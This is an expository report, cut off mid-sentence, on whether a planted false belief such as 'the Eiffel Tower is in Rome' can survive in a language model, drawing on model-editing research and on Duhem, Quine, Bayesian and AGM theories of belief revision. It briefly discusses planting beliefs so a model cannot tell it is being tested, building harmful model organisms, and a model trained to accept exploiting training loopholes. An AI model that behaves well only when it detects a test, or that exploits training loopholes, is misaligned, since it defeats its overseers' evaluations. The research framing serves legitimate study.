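# Can an Isolated False Belief Survive in a Reasoning System Whose Beliefs Support One Another?

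## What would it mean for a false belief to survive on its own?

Belief revision is how a person, or any other system that stores and uses information, changes what it accepts in response to new information. Philosophers and logicians have studied it for decades, mostly by asking what an ideally rational agent would do. More recently, researchers have begun to study it through experiments. They can make a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accept a statement they know to be false, and then examine what else has changed. A *planted falsehood* is a false statement that someone has deliberately caused a system to accept. The question is whether one planted falsehood can persist by itself in a system that otherwise reasons well and whose beliefs support one another.

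Suppose a system knows as much about Europe as a well-read adult, and someone gets it to accept that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. This is a standard example in research on language models. *But is it really in Rome*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an early version in which researchers altered a small part of a model, and the model then wrote that the tower stands across from St Peter's Basilica. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a study of how such alterations work inside a model, still uses the example.

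Many other beliefs depend on where the Eiffel Tower is. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the 1889 world's fair, which Paris hosted on the Champ de Mars, the park at the tower's foot. The tower is listed in guidebooks to Paris but not in guidebooks to Rome. If a system believes the tower is in Rome, it must either revise some of these other beliefs or hold beliefs that do not fit together.

It is much less clear which other beliefs should change. Perhaps Italy bought the tower and moved it, or perhaps the fair took place in Rome and the guidebooks are wrong. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of many possible worlds. Its example is the news that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The paper also points out that a bare statement such as "The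 Space Needle is in London" comes without the source or evidence a person would use to decide what else to change. Many beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France or that iron rusts, have no reason to change.

### Four possible outcomes

The planted falsehood is *isolated* if the system accepts and uses it while its other beliefs stay as they were. For example, the system holds that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but also that Eiffel built it on the Champ de Mars and that nobody ever took it down. The falsehood is *absorbed* if the system adjusts related beliefs to fit, for instance by coming to hold that Italian engineers re-erected the tower beside the Tiber. It is *compartmentalised* if it guides speech or action in some situations but not in others where it is equally relevant. It is *rejected* if the system never accepts it, or accepts it and later drops it.

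| Outcome | Asked where the tower is | Booking a trip to see it | Asked about the 1889 fair and the Champ de Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Rome | A ticket to Rome | The same answers as before |
| Absorbed | Rome | A ticket to Rome | New answers that fit a tower in Rome |
| Compartmentalised | Rome or Paris, depending on wording or setting | May contradict the spoken answer | May shift with wording or setting |
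| Rejected | Paris | A ticket to Paris | The same answers as before |

A single answer of "Rome" rules out very little. An examiner has to ask about related claims to tell whether the planted claim is isolated or absorbed. The examiner can detect compartmentalisation by testing the planted claim itself in different circumstances, such as with new wording, in a practical task instead of a quiz, or with a hostile questioner.

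The early models in *But is it really in Rome*, GPT-2 and GPT-J, placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome as long as the words "Eiffel Tower" appeared in the text they were continuing. Without those words, they continued a passage about Rome with the Colosseum, and a passage about Paris with the tower back in Paris. Whether the false belief was isolated or compartmentalised depends on how finely one counts beliefs. If "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "the famous tower in Paris is the Eiffel Tower" are separate beliefs, only the first had changed, and it could be called isolated. A person would treat them as a single fact, and by that standard the falsehood was compartmentalised.

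Absorption is hard to grade for a different reason: no consistency score can settle whether the Champ de Mars should have moved to Rome along with the Eiffel Tower. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) uses the same example in its instructions for raters, who score a passage's consistency with itself separately from its consistency with a second passage. A passage that puts the Champ de Mars in Paris, near the Eiffel Tower, gets full marks for agreeing with itself, although it contradicts the planted claim that the tower is in Rome. A passage that puts the Champ de Mars in Rome gets full marks for agreeing with a text about a Roman Eiffel Tower.

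### Asserted, used, or held under pressure

"Survive" also has more than one sense. The system may keep *asserting* that the tower is in Rome. It may keep *using* the claim in reasoning, for example by leaving the tower out of a one-day itinerary for Paris when no one has asked where the tower is. Or it may keep *holding* the claim after contrary evidence, such as a photograph of the tower above the Seine.

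A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, designed tests based on this difference and call what they measure *belief depth*. One of their planted claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. They tested whether a model used the claim by having it write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. They tested whether it held on to the claim by telling it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

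A single test is not enough to tell whether a false belief has survived. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (in Newton's law it weakens with the square) used the cube when it solved physics problems, but identified the claim as false when asked to criticise a text that made it. The false belief was compartmentalised, because it survived in use but not under scrutiny.

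Using a claim is also different from quoting it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) count an answer as a sign of belief only if the model acts on the false claim and never names its instructions as the source. A model that writes "according to the facts provided, the tower is in Rome" is reporting the content of its instructions without asserting that the tower is in Rome.

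### What a language model is

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", an ordinary model gives "Paris" a high probability. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. Each layer updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it, and the model uses the final list to make its prediction. To write a paragraph, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

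*Weights* are the lasting settings, usually billions of numbers, that a model acquires in training. During training, the model predicts the next word in a large amount of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the right word more probable. *Activations* are the temporary numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects the two with an older philosophical distinction between standing beliefs and passing judgments. A person has a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, whereas actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia is a passing event. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, weights would encode the standing beliefs and activations the passing judgments.

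Researchers can plant a falsehood in a model in several ways. *Prompting* puts it in the text the model reads, such as the instructions that precede a conversation. This affects only the model's activations, so the effect ends when the text is removed. *Finetuning* trains the model further on chosen material, which changes its weights, so the effect carries over into every later conversation. One form of finetuning uses thousands of machine-written documents that take the false claim for granted. In a *weight edit*, the researcher computes a direct change to a small part of the weights, meant to alter only a single fact.

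Access to a model's activations gives researchers evidence that they rarely have about people. They run the model on many statements known to be true or false, record the activations, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. One such classifier, a *linear probe*, multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers can then apply the probe to the model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". If the total falls on the same side of the threshold as the totals for true statements, the model's internal state resembles its state for statements it treats as true.

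A probe can mislead because it may find information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this problem with Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes on its activations to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a sufficiently complex probe might have computed the board from some record of the moves. The researchers therefore altered the activations, and the model's choice of moves changed to suit the altered board. Whether models internally distinguish truth from falsehood is less settled. Some researchers report that they do, but others, including Levinstein, have argued that those studies are flawed.

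### In what sense a model believes anything

Most experimenters rely on a behavioural notion of belief that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) describes several ways to predict what a thing will do. We can apply physics to it, or assume that it will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks. We can also take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's account, anything "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the full sense, and it doesn't have to meet any further condition about what is inside its head. So a model believes that the tower is in Rome if we can predict a stable pattern in its answers and actions by assuming that it does.

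Chalmers offers a way to set aside the question of whether a model has a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature and aim at a target without a mental life, and a model can represent where the tower stands in much the same way.

Stability is the harder requirement. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt Dennett's view and show how much a model's apparent beliefs depend on context. They told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival Chinese model, and found it very difficult to persuade Gemini otherwise. But when they gave models more theatrical roles, such as a Secret Service agent guarding a bunker under the White House, the models nearly always returned to their real identity after a single remark that the roleplay was over. They think the Qwen instruction may have changed what Gemini believed, whereas the bunker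 instruction seems more like an invitation to perform. It is hard to tell a changed belief from a performance using a single answer.

Hase and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, about whether a model has beliefs of its own. A model learns from text by millions of authors who disagree, and it may be closer to a *simulator* of agents than to an agent. If so, it has no single view about the tower, and it is unclear whose belief an edit has changed. Or the model may be closer to a *database*, which does not itself aim to be consistent, so the people who built it are responsible for any contradictions. However, Hase and colleagues note that the later stages of training reward truthful and consistent answers, which may give a model something like views of its own. They do not think anyone knows how far that has gone. This makes it hard to tell why a planted falsehood has failed to spread to related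 beliefs. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating its sources.

Models that carry out long tasks give an interpreter more evidence than models that only chat. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe a coding agent, which plans, writes and tests software over many steps, as having beliefs about the code. They still consider it an open question whether that description is right, partly because such agents take their goals from the user and start each session afresh.

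Dennett tells of a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to settle a bet, asked whether rabbits are birds, and swore when the answer was no. Dennett thinks it would take some story to persuade us that the man really believed they were, because false beliefs "grow in a culture medium of true beliefs". Someone who thinks the Eiffel Tower is in Rome because a clever and honest friend said so has other beliefs that support the false one, while a model given the same falsehood by an edit to its weights does not. The more isolated the falsehood is, the weaker the case for calling it a belief.

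The other argument, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, is Grace Helton's claim that a belief must be able to change in response to strong contrary evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model's fixed weights do not rule this out, because the model adapts to what it reads within a conversation, even if it loses those changes afterwards. If Helton is right, a planted falsehood that no evidence could shift would not be a belief, even if it lasted.

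### Why anyone plants falsehoods

One reason to plant a false belief in a model is to test it. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, so an evaluator may want it to believe that the situation is real. Sutradhar and Roger give this as a main use of planted beliefs, along with building *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give some trait, often a harmful one, to study it. Another use is to overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Researchers also plant beliefs to learn how training shapes later behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) planted the claim that exploiting loopholes in training tasks is acceptable. Their model endorsed the claim in tests, but its later learning did not change accordingly.

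These purposes call for different outcomes. An evaluator needs the model to act on the falsehood for the length of the test, with enough related beliefs adjusted that no inconsistency reveals the test. Someone who replaces a step in the recipe for a pathogen needs the falsehood to be isolated, so that the model's other beliefs about biology stay correct. The false step also has to appear however the user asks, even when the user insists on the real step.

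## Does confirmation holism rule out a lone false belief?

Confirmation holism is the view that evidence can test statements only in groups. If that is right, an observation can count against a planted falsehood only in combination with other beliefs. This does not make an isolated falsehood impossible, and the original argument, which was about experiments in physics, helps to show why.

### Duhem's argument

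The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of his 1906 book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, asked what a physicist learns when a prediction fails. A hypothesis in physics implies nothing observable on its own. To get a prediction out of it, the physicist has to add *auxiliary assumptions*, which are background statements about such things as how the instruments work. The argument then runs:

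1. Hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A together imply observation O.
2. O does not occur.
3. So H and A are not all true.

These steps do not single out H as false. A physicist who blames H assumes that A is true, so the conclusion that H is false is only as secure as the physicist's confidence in A.

One of Duhem's examples concerns polarised light. Franz Neumann had assumed that the light's vibration is parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, two overlapping beams should produce light and dark bands parallel to a glass plate. The bands did not appear, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by assuming that brightness depends on the average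 potential energy instead.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness is from its effects on the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

### Quine's web

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951) extended the argument from physics to everything a person believes, including casual facts of geography, mathematics and logic. He described these beliefs as a single fabric that touches experience only along its edges, and later called it a "web of belief". He argued that when experience conflicts with our beliefs, something has to change, but we have a great deal of choice about what.

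For Quine, saying that a belief is near the edge just means that people would readily give it up in response to some particular experience. His example is the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. A walk down the street could lead someone to drop it, "together with related statements on the same topic", without changing their other beliefs. The laws of physics and logic lie nearer the centre because people would revise them only as a last resort. Logicians later formalised this difference as a ranking of beliefs called an entrenchment ordering. Jerry Fodor turned Quine's picture into a claim about how minds decide what to believe.

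Quine argued that "any statement can be held true come what may", provided that one makes drastic enough adjustments elsewhere. He also argued that anyone who re-evaluates one statement must re-evaluate some others, because they are logically connected. A false belief can therefore survive, but these connections make it hard for it to survive alone.

In 1991 Quine wrote that his earlier statement of holism had been "needlessly strong", because a cluster of sentences just large enough to imply something observable could take the place of the whole of science. Verhaegh argues in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that this changed only the emphasis of Quine's view, though many readers took it as a retreat. Quine still thought that, strictly speaking, every prediction involves the whole of science, since scientists could always respond to a failed prediction by revising the logic or language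 that all the clusters share. But he had come to regard this as a legalism, and he accepted that in practice scientists can assess and revise widely separate areas independently.

The moderate version of holism is more useful for thinking about planted falsehoods because it explains why a false belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome need not change beliefs about the chemistry of rust.

### Keeping the tower in Rome

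Suppose a system believes that the tower is in Rome and then sees a photograph of it above the Seine. The photograph contradicts the belief only if the camera recorded what was in front of it, the structure in the picture is the original tower, and the Seine does not flow through Rome. The system can keep the belief by dropping any one of these auxiliary assumptions.

Each of these revisions requires further revisions. If the photograph is a fake, then so are millions of others, and someone put enormous effort into making them. If the structure in Paris is a replica, then someone built it, and visitors have bought tickets to a copy. If the Seine is elsewhere, then the map of Italy has to change. Quine also allowed for revising the statements that connect one belief to another, so the system could give up the principle that a tower stands in only one city at a time. It could then keep all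 its old beliefs about the tower, including that it stands in Paris, but it would need some reason why the principle still holds for every other building.

So the false belief can survive, but other beliefs have to change with it, and in this report's terms it is absorbed. How many have to change depends on the false belief. One about the houses on Elm Street might affect only a few related beliefs, while one about gravity would affect a great many.

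This conclusion applies to systems that keep their beliefs consistent and work out their consequences. Holism describes what consistency requires, but a real system may fail to meet those requirements, as the early edited language models did. Confirmation holism therefore allows for an isolated false belief, but implies that a system with one has made a mistake somewhere.

### Is there always an adjustment to be had?

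The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that Quine had claimed too much. In Verhaegh's reconstruction, saving H from a failed prediction requires replacing A with an A′ that, together with H, implies what people actually observed. Duhem's three steps do not show that any such A′ exists, and if none does, H must be given up.

One can always produce an A′ by changing what words mean. Grünbaum's example is the hypothesis that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans. People drink buttermilk and stay well, but a defender could keep the sentence by deciding that "ordinary buttermilk" will now mean arsenic. Grünbaum concluded that Quine's thesis is false if it excludes such redefinitions and trivial if it allows them.

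Quine answered in a letter of 1962 that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial". He had needed it only as a step in a larger argument questioning whether anyone can cleanly separate a change of meaning from a change of fact. The objection applies less to Duhem. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem denied only that experiments can conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis, and that this does not imply that one can save any hypothesis by adjusting others. Roger Ariew likewise thinks that some of the theses critics attribute to Duhem would be better attributed to Quine.

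Grünbaum seems right that the belief's survival is not guaranteed. But he sets a high standard by requiring the defender to explain the awkward observation. A system can also drop an auxiliary assumption without replacing it. It would then believe that the tower is in Rome and that something is wrong with the photograph, without any idea what. That position is consistent, and people often take it. In the case of the tower, a replacement is easy to find anyway, since the replica story fits the photograph, although nobody should believe it.

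### Where to put the blame

This leads to another common complaint, that holism gives no rule for deciding which belief to give up. Astronomers faced the same logical problem twice, when Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted orbits. For Uranus, they kept Newton's law of gravity, gave up their assumption about the number of planets, and found Neptune. For Mercury, Newton's law turned out to be at fault, and Einstein's theory of relativity explained the orbit.

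Elliott Sober has argued that scientists nonetheless distinguish between the hypothesis they are testing and the assumptions they use to test it. If a woman is surprised by a positive pregnancy test, she may reasonably wonder whether it is a false positive. But it would be unreasonable for her to change her mind about how reliable such tests are in general, because finding that out takes a different experiment. Verhaegh replies that Quine could agree with all of this, because Quine claimed that logic alone leaves open which belief to revise and never denied that some choices are less reasonable than others.

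Duhem thought that "good sense" also guides the choice. After Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot stopped defending the theory that light consists of projectiles. Biot could have revised the theory again without contradicting himself, but by then doing so would have been unreasonable. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that physicists can quarrel over it for years. Quine offered two maxims, to keep the system simple and to disturb it as little as possible, but saw no hope of turning them into a mechanical procedure.

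### Dorling's calculation

Bayesians think they can do better by treating degrees of belief as probabilities and revising them by a fixed rule. They multiply the probability of each possibility by how likely it made the new evidence, then rescale the results to add up to 1. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling applied this rule to an episode in which astronomers had dismissed a failed prediction.

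The moon appeared to be speeding up very gradually. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers considered the result a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the same observations now contradicted the theory. Astronomers hardly lost confidence in it. Instead, they gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too weak to matter.

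Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, goes through the figures again. An astronomer of the time might have given the theory (T) a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about friction (A) a probability of 0.6, and treated the two as independent. If A is false, some poorly understood influence is at work, and Dorling gives it a 1 in 20 chance of producing an effect of the observed size. If A is true and T is false, a rival to Newton's theory has to explain the effect. Hardly any of the rivals could, and Dorling gives those that might a fiftieth of the rivals' total probability, which makes the chance of the observation 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000.

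| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of the observation | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The theory slips from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary assumption collapses from 0.6 to 0.003.

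Newton's theory survives mainly because nearly every serious rival had just as much trouble explaining the moon's motion. Dorling had thought it survived because it started out more probable than A, but on closer analysis he found that this plays only a small part. If T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, T still falls only to 0.56, while A drops to 0.067. Dorling contrasts this case with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards under capitalism would fall. They rose, as plenty of plausible rival theories had predicted, so the failure did real damage to Marx's theory.

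The belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is in Marx's position because it has an excellent rival, the belief that the tower is in Paris. Suppose a system is 90% sure of Rome and 99% sure that a photograph showing the tower in Paris is genuine, and that a forger would be as likely to produce this picture as an honest photographer in Paris. After seeing it, the system should be about 8% sure of Rome and still 91% sure of the photograph. It would still favour Rome only if it had started more than 99% sure. A planted falsehood with a good rival therefore survives only if the system is very confident of it from the start or doesn't do this calculation.

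Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, denies that any of this solves Duhem's problem. Dorling's figures reproduce the astronomers' conclusion, but they do not show that the astronomers were right. If all the probabilities he assigns to T and A were swapped, the failed prediction would count against the theory instead. Swapping only the two starting probabilities is not enough, as Dorling's own variant shows. Mayo wants scientists to test the auxiliary assumption separately. In her view, until tidal friction has passed a demanding test of its own, the failed prediction is no reason to reject either the theory or the assumption.

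The objection is especially serious for planted beliefs, because whoever plants a falsehood may also set the system's confidence in it, and Bayes's rule updates from that starting point as it would from any other.

### How long can an excuse last?

Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), looked for a general formula. He considered evidence whose only effect is to show that a hypothesis and an auxiliary assumption are not both true. If the two are independent and start with probabilities p and q, the hypothesis ends up at

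p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

The hypothesis always loses some probability, but it loses less when its starting probability is high and the auxiliary's is low. The photograph of the tower was an example. With Dorling's starting figures, the formula lowers the theory's probability from 0.9 to 0.78 and the auxiliary's from 0.6 to 0.13.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this idealisation is much stronger than it looks, because real evidence usually does more than rule out one combination. Strevens defended his treatment in a reply. In the moon example, the auxiliary's probability ended at 0.003, far below 0.13, because almost none of Newton's rivals could explain the observation unless the auxiliary was false. The formula leaves that information out, so although it is a good guide to the effect of the clash itself, it is a poor substitute for the full calculation when rival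 explanations differ this much.

Samuel Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, applies the same kind of reasoning to ordinary people. He argues that even a perfectly rational reasoner can be stubborn if there are auxiliary hypotheses to blame instead of the central belief. Psychologists often attribute such stubbornness to mental shortcuts or wishful thinking. According to *When Rituals Fail*, the key condition is that the central belief starts out much stronger than the auxiliaries. In that article's example, a rainmaking ritual brings no rain, but believers can conclude that someone in the community broke a taboo and go on trusting the ritual.

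Whether this can continue indefinitely depends on whether each failure requires giving up a new assumption. Suppose that Newton's theory had kept failing, that each failure required giving up a new auxiliary assumption with a probability of 0.6, and that the same small group of rivals had predicted every failure. On Dorling's figures, the theory's probability would be 0.87 after three failures, 0.61 after six and 0.41 after seven. Giving up one assumption lowers the theory's probability only slightly, but the effects multiply. If giving up a single assumption accounts for all the failures, the theory's probability falls only at the first failure and then stays at about 0.897.

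A broken taboo explains one dry season, but "God has a higher plan", an explanation mentioned in *Evidential Vulnerability of Religious Beliefs in the Context of Petitionary Prayers*, fits any outcome. Even so, that study found that most believers were only partly shielded from contrary evidence. Answered prayers raised belief more than unanswered ones lowered it, but unanswered prayers still had some effect. Eric Mandelbaum doubts that Bayesian accounts describe people at all, and thinks belief change works more like an immune system that protects the self.

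Something like a worldwide conspiracy to hide the tower's location could protect the belief that it is in Rome indefinitely, because it would explain away every photograph, ticket and guidebook. But such a conspiracy is very improbable to begin with, and a system that accepted it would also have to revise its beliefs about governments, newspapers and tourists' honesty. Excuses that can protect a falsehood indefinitely tend to disturb the most other beliefs. A falsehood with a small, local excuse stays more isolated but is easier to dislodge.

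### When the sentence changes its meaning

Holism about meaning is a separate claim from the holism about evidence discussed so far. It holds that what a sentence means depends on its connections to many other sentences. If this is true, a system that changes enough of the connected sentences will mean something different by the same words.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore, whom Verhaegh quotes on this point, use the example of the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's experiments discredited the theory. Fodor and Lepore point out that one can still assert "burning is the liberation of phlogiston" if the sentence now means that Greycat has whiskers. Keeping the sentence in this way doesn't preserve the claim it originally made.

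The same can happen to a planted falsehood. Suppose a system asserts that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and then describes the tower as an ancient stone arena where gladiators fought. It is apparently now using "Eiffel Tower" to mean the Colosseum, in which case its claim is true. This limits how far a system can absorb a falsehood, because some neighbouring beliefs must change to keep the system consistent, but if too many change, there is no false belief left. On the most extreme form of meaning holism, any change of belief alters the meaning of every sentence, so it would make no sense to ask whether a system's other beliefs had stayed the same. That question makes sense only if some connections matter more to meaning than others.

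Quine thought it was nonsense to divide the truth of a single statement into a part that comes from language and a part that comes from fact, so he would not have drawn a sharp line between using a word differently and holding a false belief. But he did notice that when a speaker denies something obvious, listeners usually decide that the speaker is using a word in an unusual way. A system that is well informed about everything else but says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome raises the same suspicion, which we can check by asking it to describe the tower. If it answers that the tower is made of iron, is about 330 metres tall and was built by Gustave Eiffel's company, it means the same tower as everyone else and is wrong about where it stands.

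## What does minimal-change revision predict when a falsehood is accepted?

Quine's advice to disturb a system of beliefs as little as possible was only a maxim. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's *On the logic of theory change* (1985) helped turn it into a mathematical theory, known as AGM theory after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying how legal codes change, while Gärdenfors had been working on the logic of "if" sentences. The theory describes what an ideally rational agent believes after accepting a new sentence. Its guiding principle, *minimal change*, is that the agent should give up no more than it must. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, still describe AGM theory as the dominant approach.

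### Belief sets and how they change

A *belief set*, K, contains all the sentences an agent accepts and everything that follows from them. If the agent believes that the tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France, its belief set also contains "The tower is in France" and even "The tower is in Paris or pigs fly". No real agent thinks of all these consequences, so the philosopher Isaac Levi took a belief set to contain what an agent is committed to believing, beyond what it actually believes.

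The theory has three operations:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that now follows, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, gives up p without accepting its negation. The agent also has to give up enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision*, K ∗ p, adds p and keeps the belief set consistent.

The *Levi identity* builds revision out of the other two operations. With ¬p for "not p", it is

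K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To accept that the tower is in Rome, the agent first gives up the belief that it is not in Rome, then adds the new sentence. The order matters because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. An agent that added the new sentence first would believe every sentence in the language, and no later step could recover which ones it believed before.

### The postulates

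AGM theory gives rules, called postulates, that any rational revision has to satisfy, but it doesn't calculate a new belief set. In the table, Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from X, ∈ means "is in", and ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The new belief set contains everything that follows from it | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) |
| Success | The agent accepts the new sentence | p ∈ K ∗ p |
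| Inclusion | The agent believes nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs plus p | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p |
| Vacuity | If p contradicts nothing, the agent simply adds it | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p |
| Consistency | The new belief set is consistent, unless p contradicts itself | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect | If p and q are equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q |
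| Superexpansion | Learning p and q together yields nothing beyond learning p and then adding q | K ∗ (p & q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q |
| Subexpansion | If q is still possible after learning p, learning both together yields at least as much as learning p and then adding q | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p & q) |

None of these rules depends on whether the new belief is true, so an agent that accepts a planted falsehood has to revise its beliefs exactly as it would for a real discovery.

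The effect depends on what the agent believed before. If it had no view about where the tower was, Vacuity lets it keep every old belief. If it believes that Rome is in Italy, it will also come to believe that the tower is. A falsehood about an unfamiliar subject can therefore be close to isolated. If the agent believed that the tower was not in Rome, it has to give up that belief and enough others that the rest no longer imply it. The falsehood is then absorbed and cannot be compartmentalised, because the agent has one consistent belief set for all situations.

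Success also prevents the agent from rejecting the falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the six basic postulates. An agent might reasonably find some statements so implausible that nothing could make it believe them, and logicians have developed alternatives that allow for this. In Makinson's *screened revision*, the agent accepts a new sentence only if it is consistent with a set of core beliefs that the agent never gives up. In *selective revision*, the agent can accept part of what it hears. If it is told that the tower is in Rome and 600 metres tall, it might accept only the location.

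### Four ways to put the tower in Rome

Suppose a system starts with four beliefs:

1. The tower is in Paris.
2. Paris is in France.
3. Rome is in Italy.
4. The tower stands in one place, so it is not in both France and Italy.

The system now accepts that the tower is in Rome. The first two beliefs imply that the tower is in France, the third and the new one imply that it is in Italy, and according to the fourth it cannot be in both. Giving up any one of the four old beliefs removes the contradiction.

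| Belief given up | What the system now believes |
|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris | The tower is in Rome and not in Paris |
| Paris is in France | The tower is in Paris and in Rome, and Paris is outside France, perhaps as a district of Rome |
| Rome is in Italy | The tower is in Paris and in Rome, and Rome is outside Italy, perhaps as a district of Paris |
| The tower stands in one place | The tower is in both France and Italy |

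All four rows are consistent, each gives up just one of the listed beliefs, and the postulates allow any of them. Nearly everyone would choose the first, but that choice has to come from something other than logic, such as a ranking of the beliefs by entrenchment. Almeida and Casals point out that the theory requires some such ranking but offers little guidance on where to get one. Two systems with identical beliefs could therefore revise them differently after accepting the same falsehood, and neither would be irrational.

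### Keeping too much and keeping too little

In 1982 Alchourrón and Makinson examined the two simplest ways to use the principle of minimal change to determine which beliefs change, and both give very bad results.

One policy is to keep as much of the old belief set as possible. Take any question on which the system had no opinion, such as whether Julius Caesar was left-handed. Because it used to believe that the tower was not in Rome, its belief set contained both of these sentences:

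- The tower is not in Rome, or Caesar was left-handed.
- The tower is not in Rome, or Caesar was not left-handed.

A system that believes the tower is not in Rome also believes "the tower is not in Rome or Caesar was left-handed" and "the tower is not in Rome or Caesar was not left-handed", because both follow from that belief. Together these two sentences imply that the tower is not in Rome, so the system has to give up one of them before it can accept that the tower is in Rome. Under minimal change, it keeps the other. Once it accepts that the tower is in Rome, the sentence it kept implies an answer to whether Caesar was left-handed. The same argument works for every other question, so the system ends up with an opinion about everything.

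The cautious alternative is to consider every way of keeping as much as possible and retain only the beliefs they all share. Suppose the system believes that iron rusts. Its old belief set also contained "The tower is not in Rome, or iron does not rust", which follows from its belief that the tower is not in Rome. This sentence and "Iron rusts" together imply that the tower is not in Rome, so one way of keeping as much as possible keeps the sentence and gives up "Iron rusts", and the system therefore loses that belief. For the same reason, it loses every other belief that the new sentence does not imply, which leaves Cn(p), the new sentence and its consequences.

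The 1985 paper proposed a compromise called *partial meet* contraction, in which the agent picks the best of the maximal options and keeps only the beliefs they share. A possible world is a complete description of how things might be. The first policy picks a single world in which the tower is in Rome, the second treats all such worlds as equally open, and a sensible agent considers only the most plausible of them.

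### Do unrelated beliefs stay put?

A revision policy can satisfy all eight postulates even if, whenever a new sentence contradicts existing beliefs, it discards everything except that sentence and its consequences. AGM theory alone therefore cannot guarantee that a system will still believe that iron rusts after it accepts that the tower is in Rome. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision*, describe an even stranger case, in which an agent believes two unrelated sentences, learns that one is false, and concludes that the other is false too. For example, an agent that learns the tower is not in Paris might conclude that iron does not rust. This happens if the agent keeps "The tower is in Paris, or iron does not rust" rather than "Iron rusts".

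Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, proposed an additional axiom to prevent this. He noted that his own beliefs covered such matters as where his children were, the state of his teeth and a coming election in India. A mistake about his children should not change his mind about the election. The axiom is:

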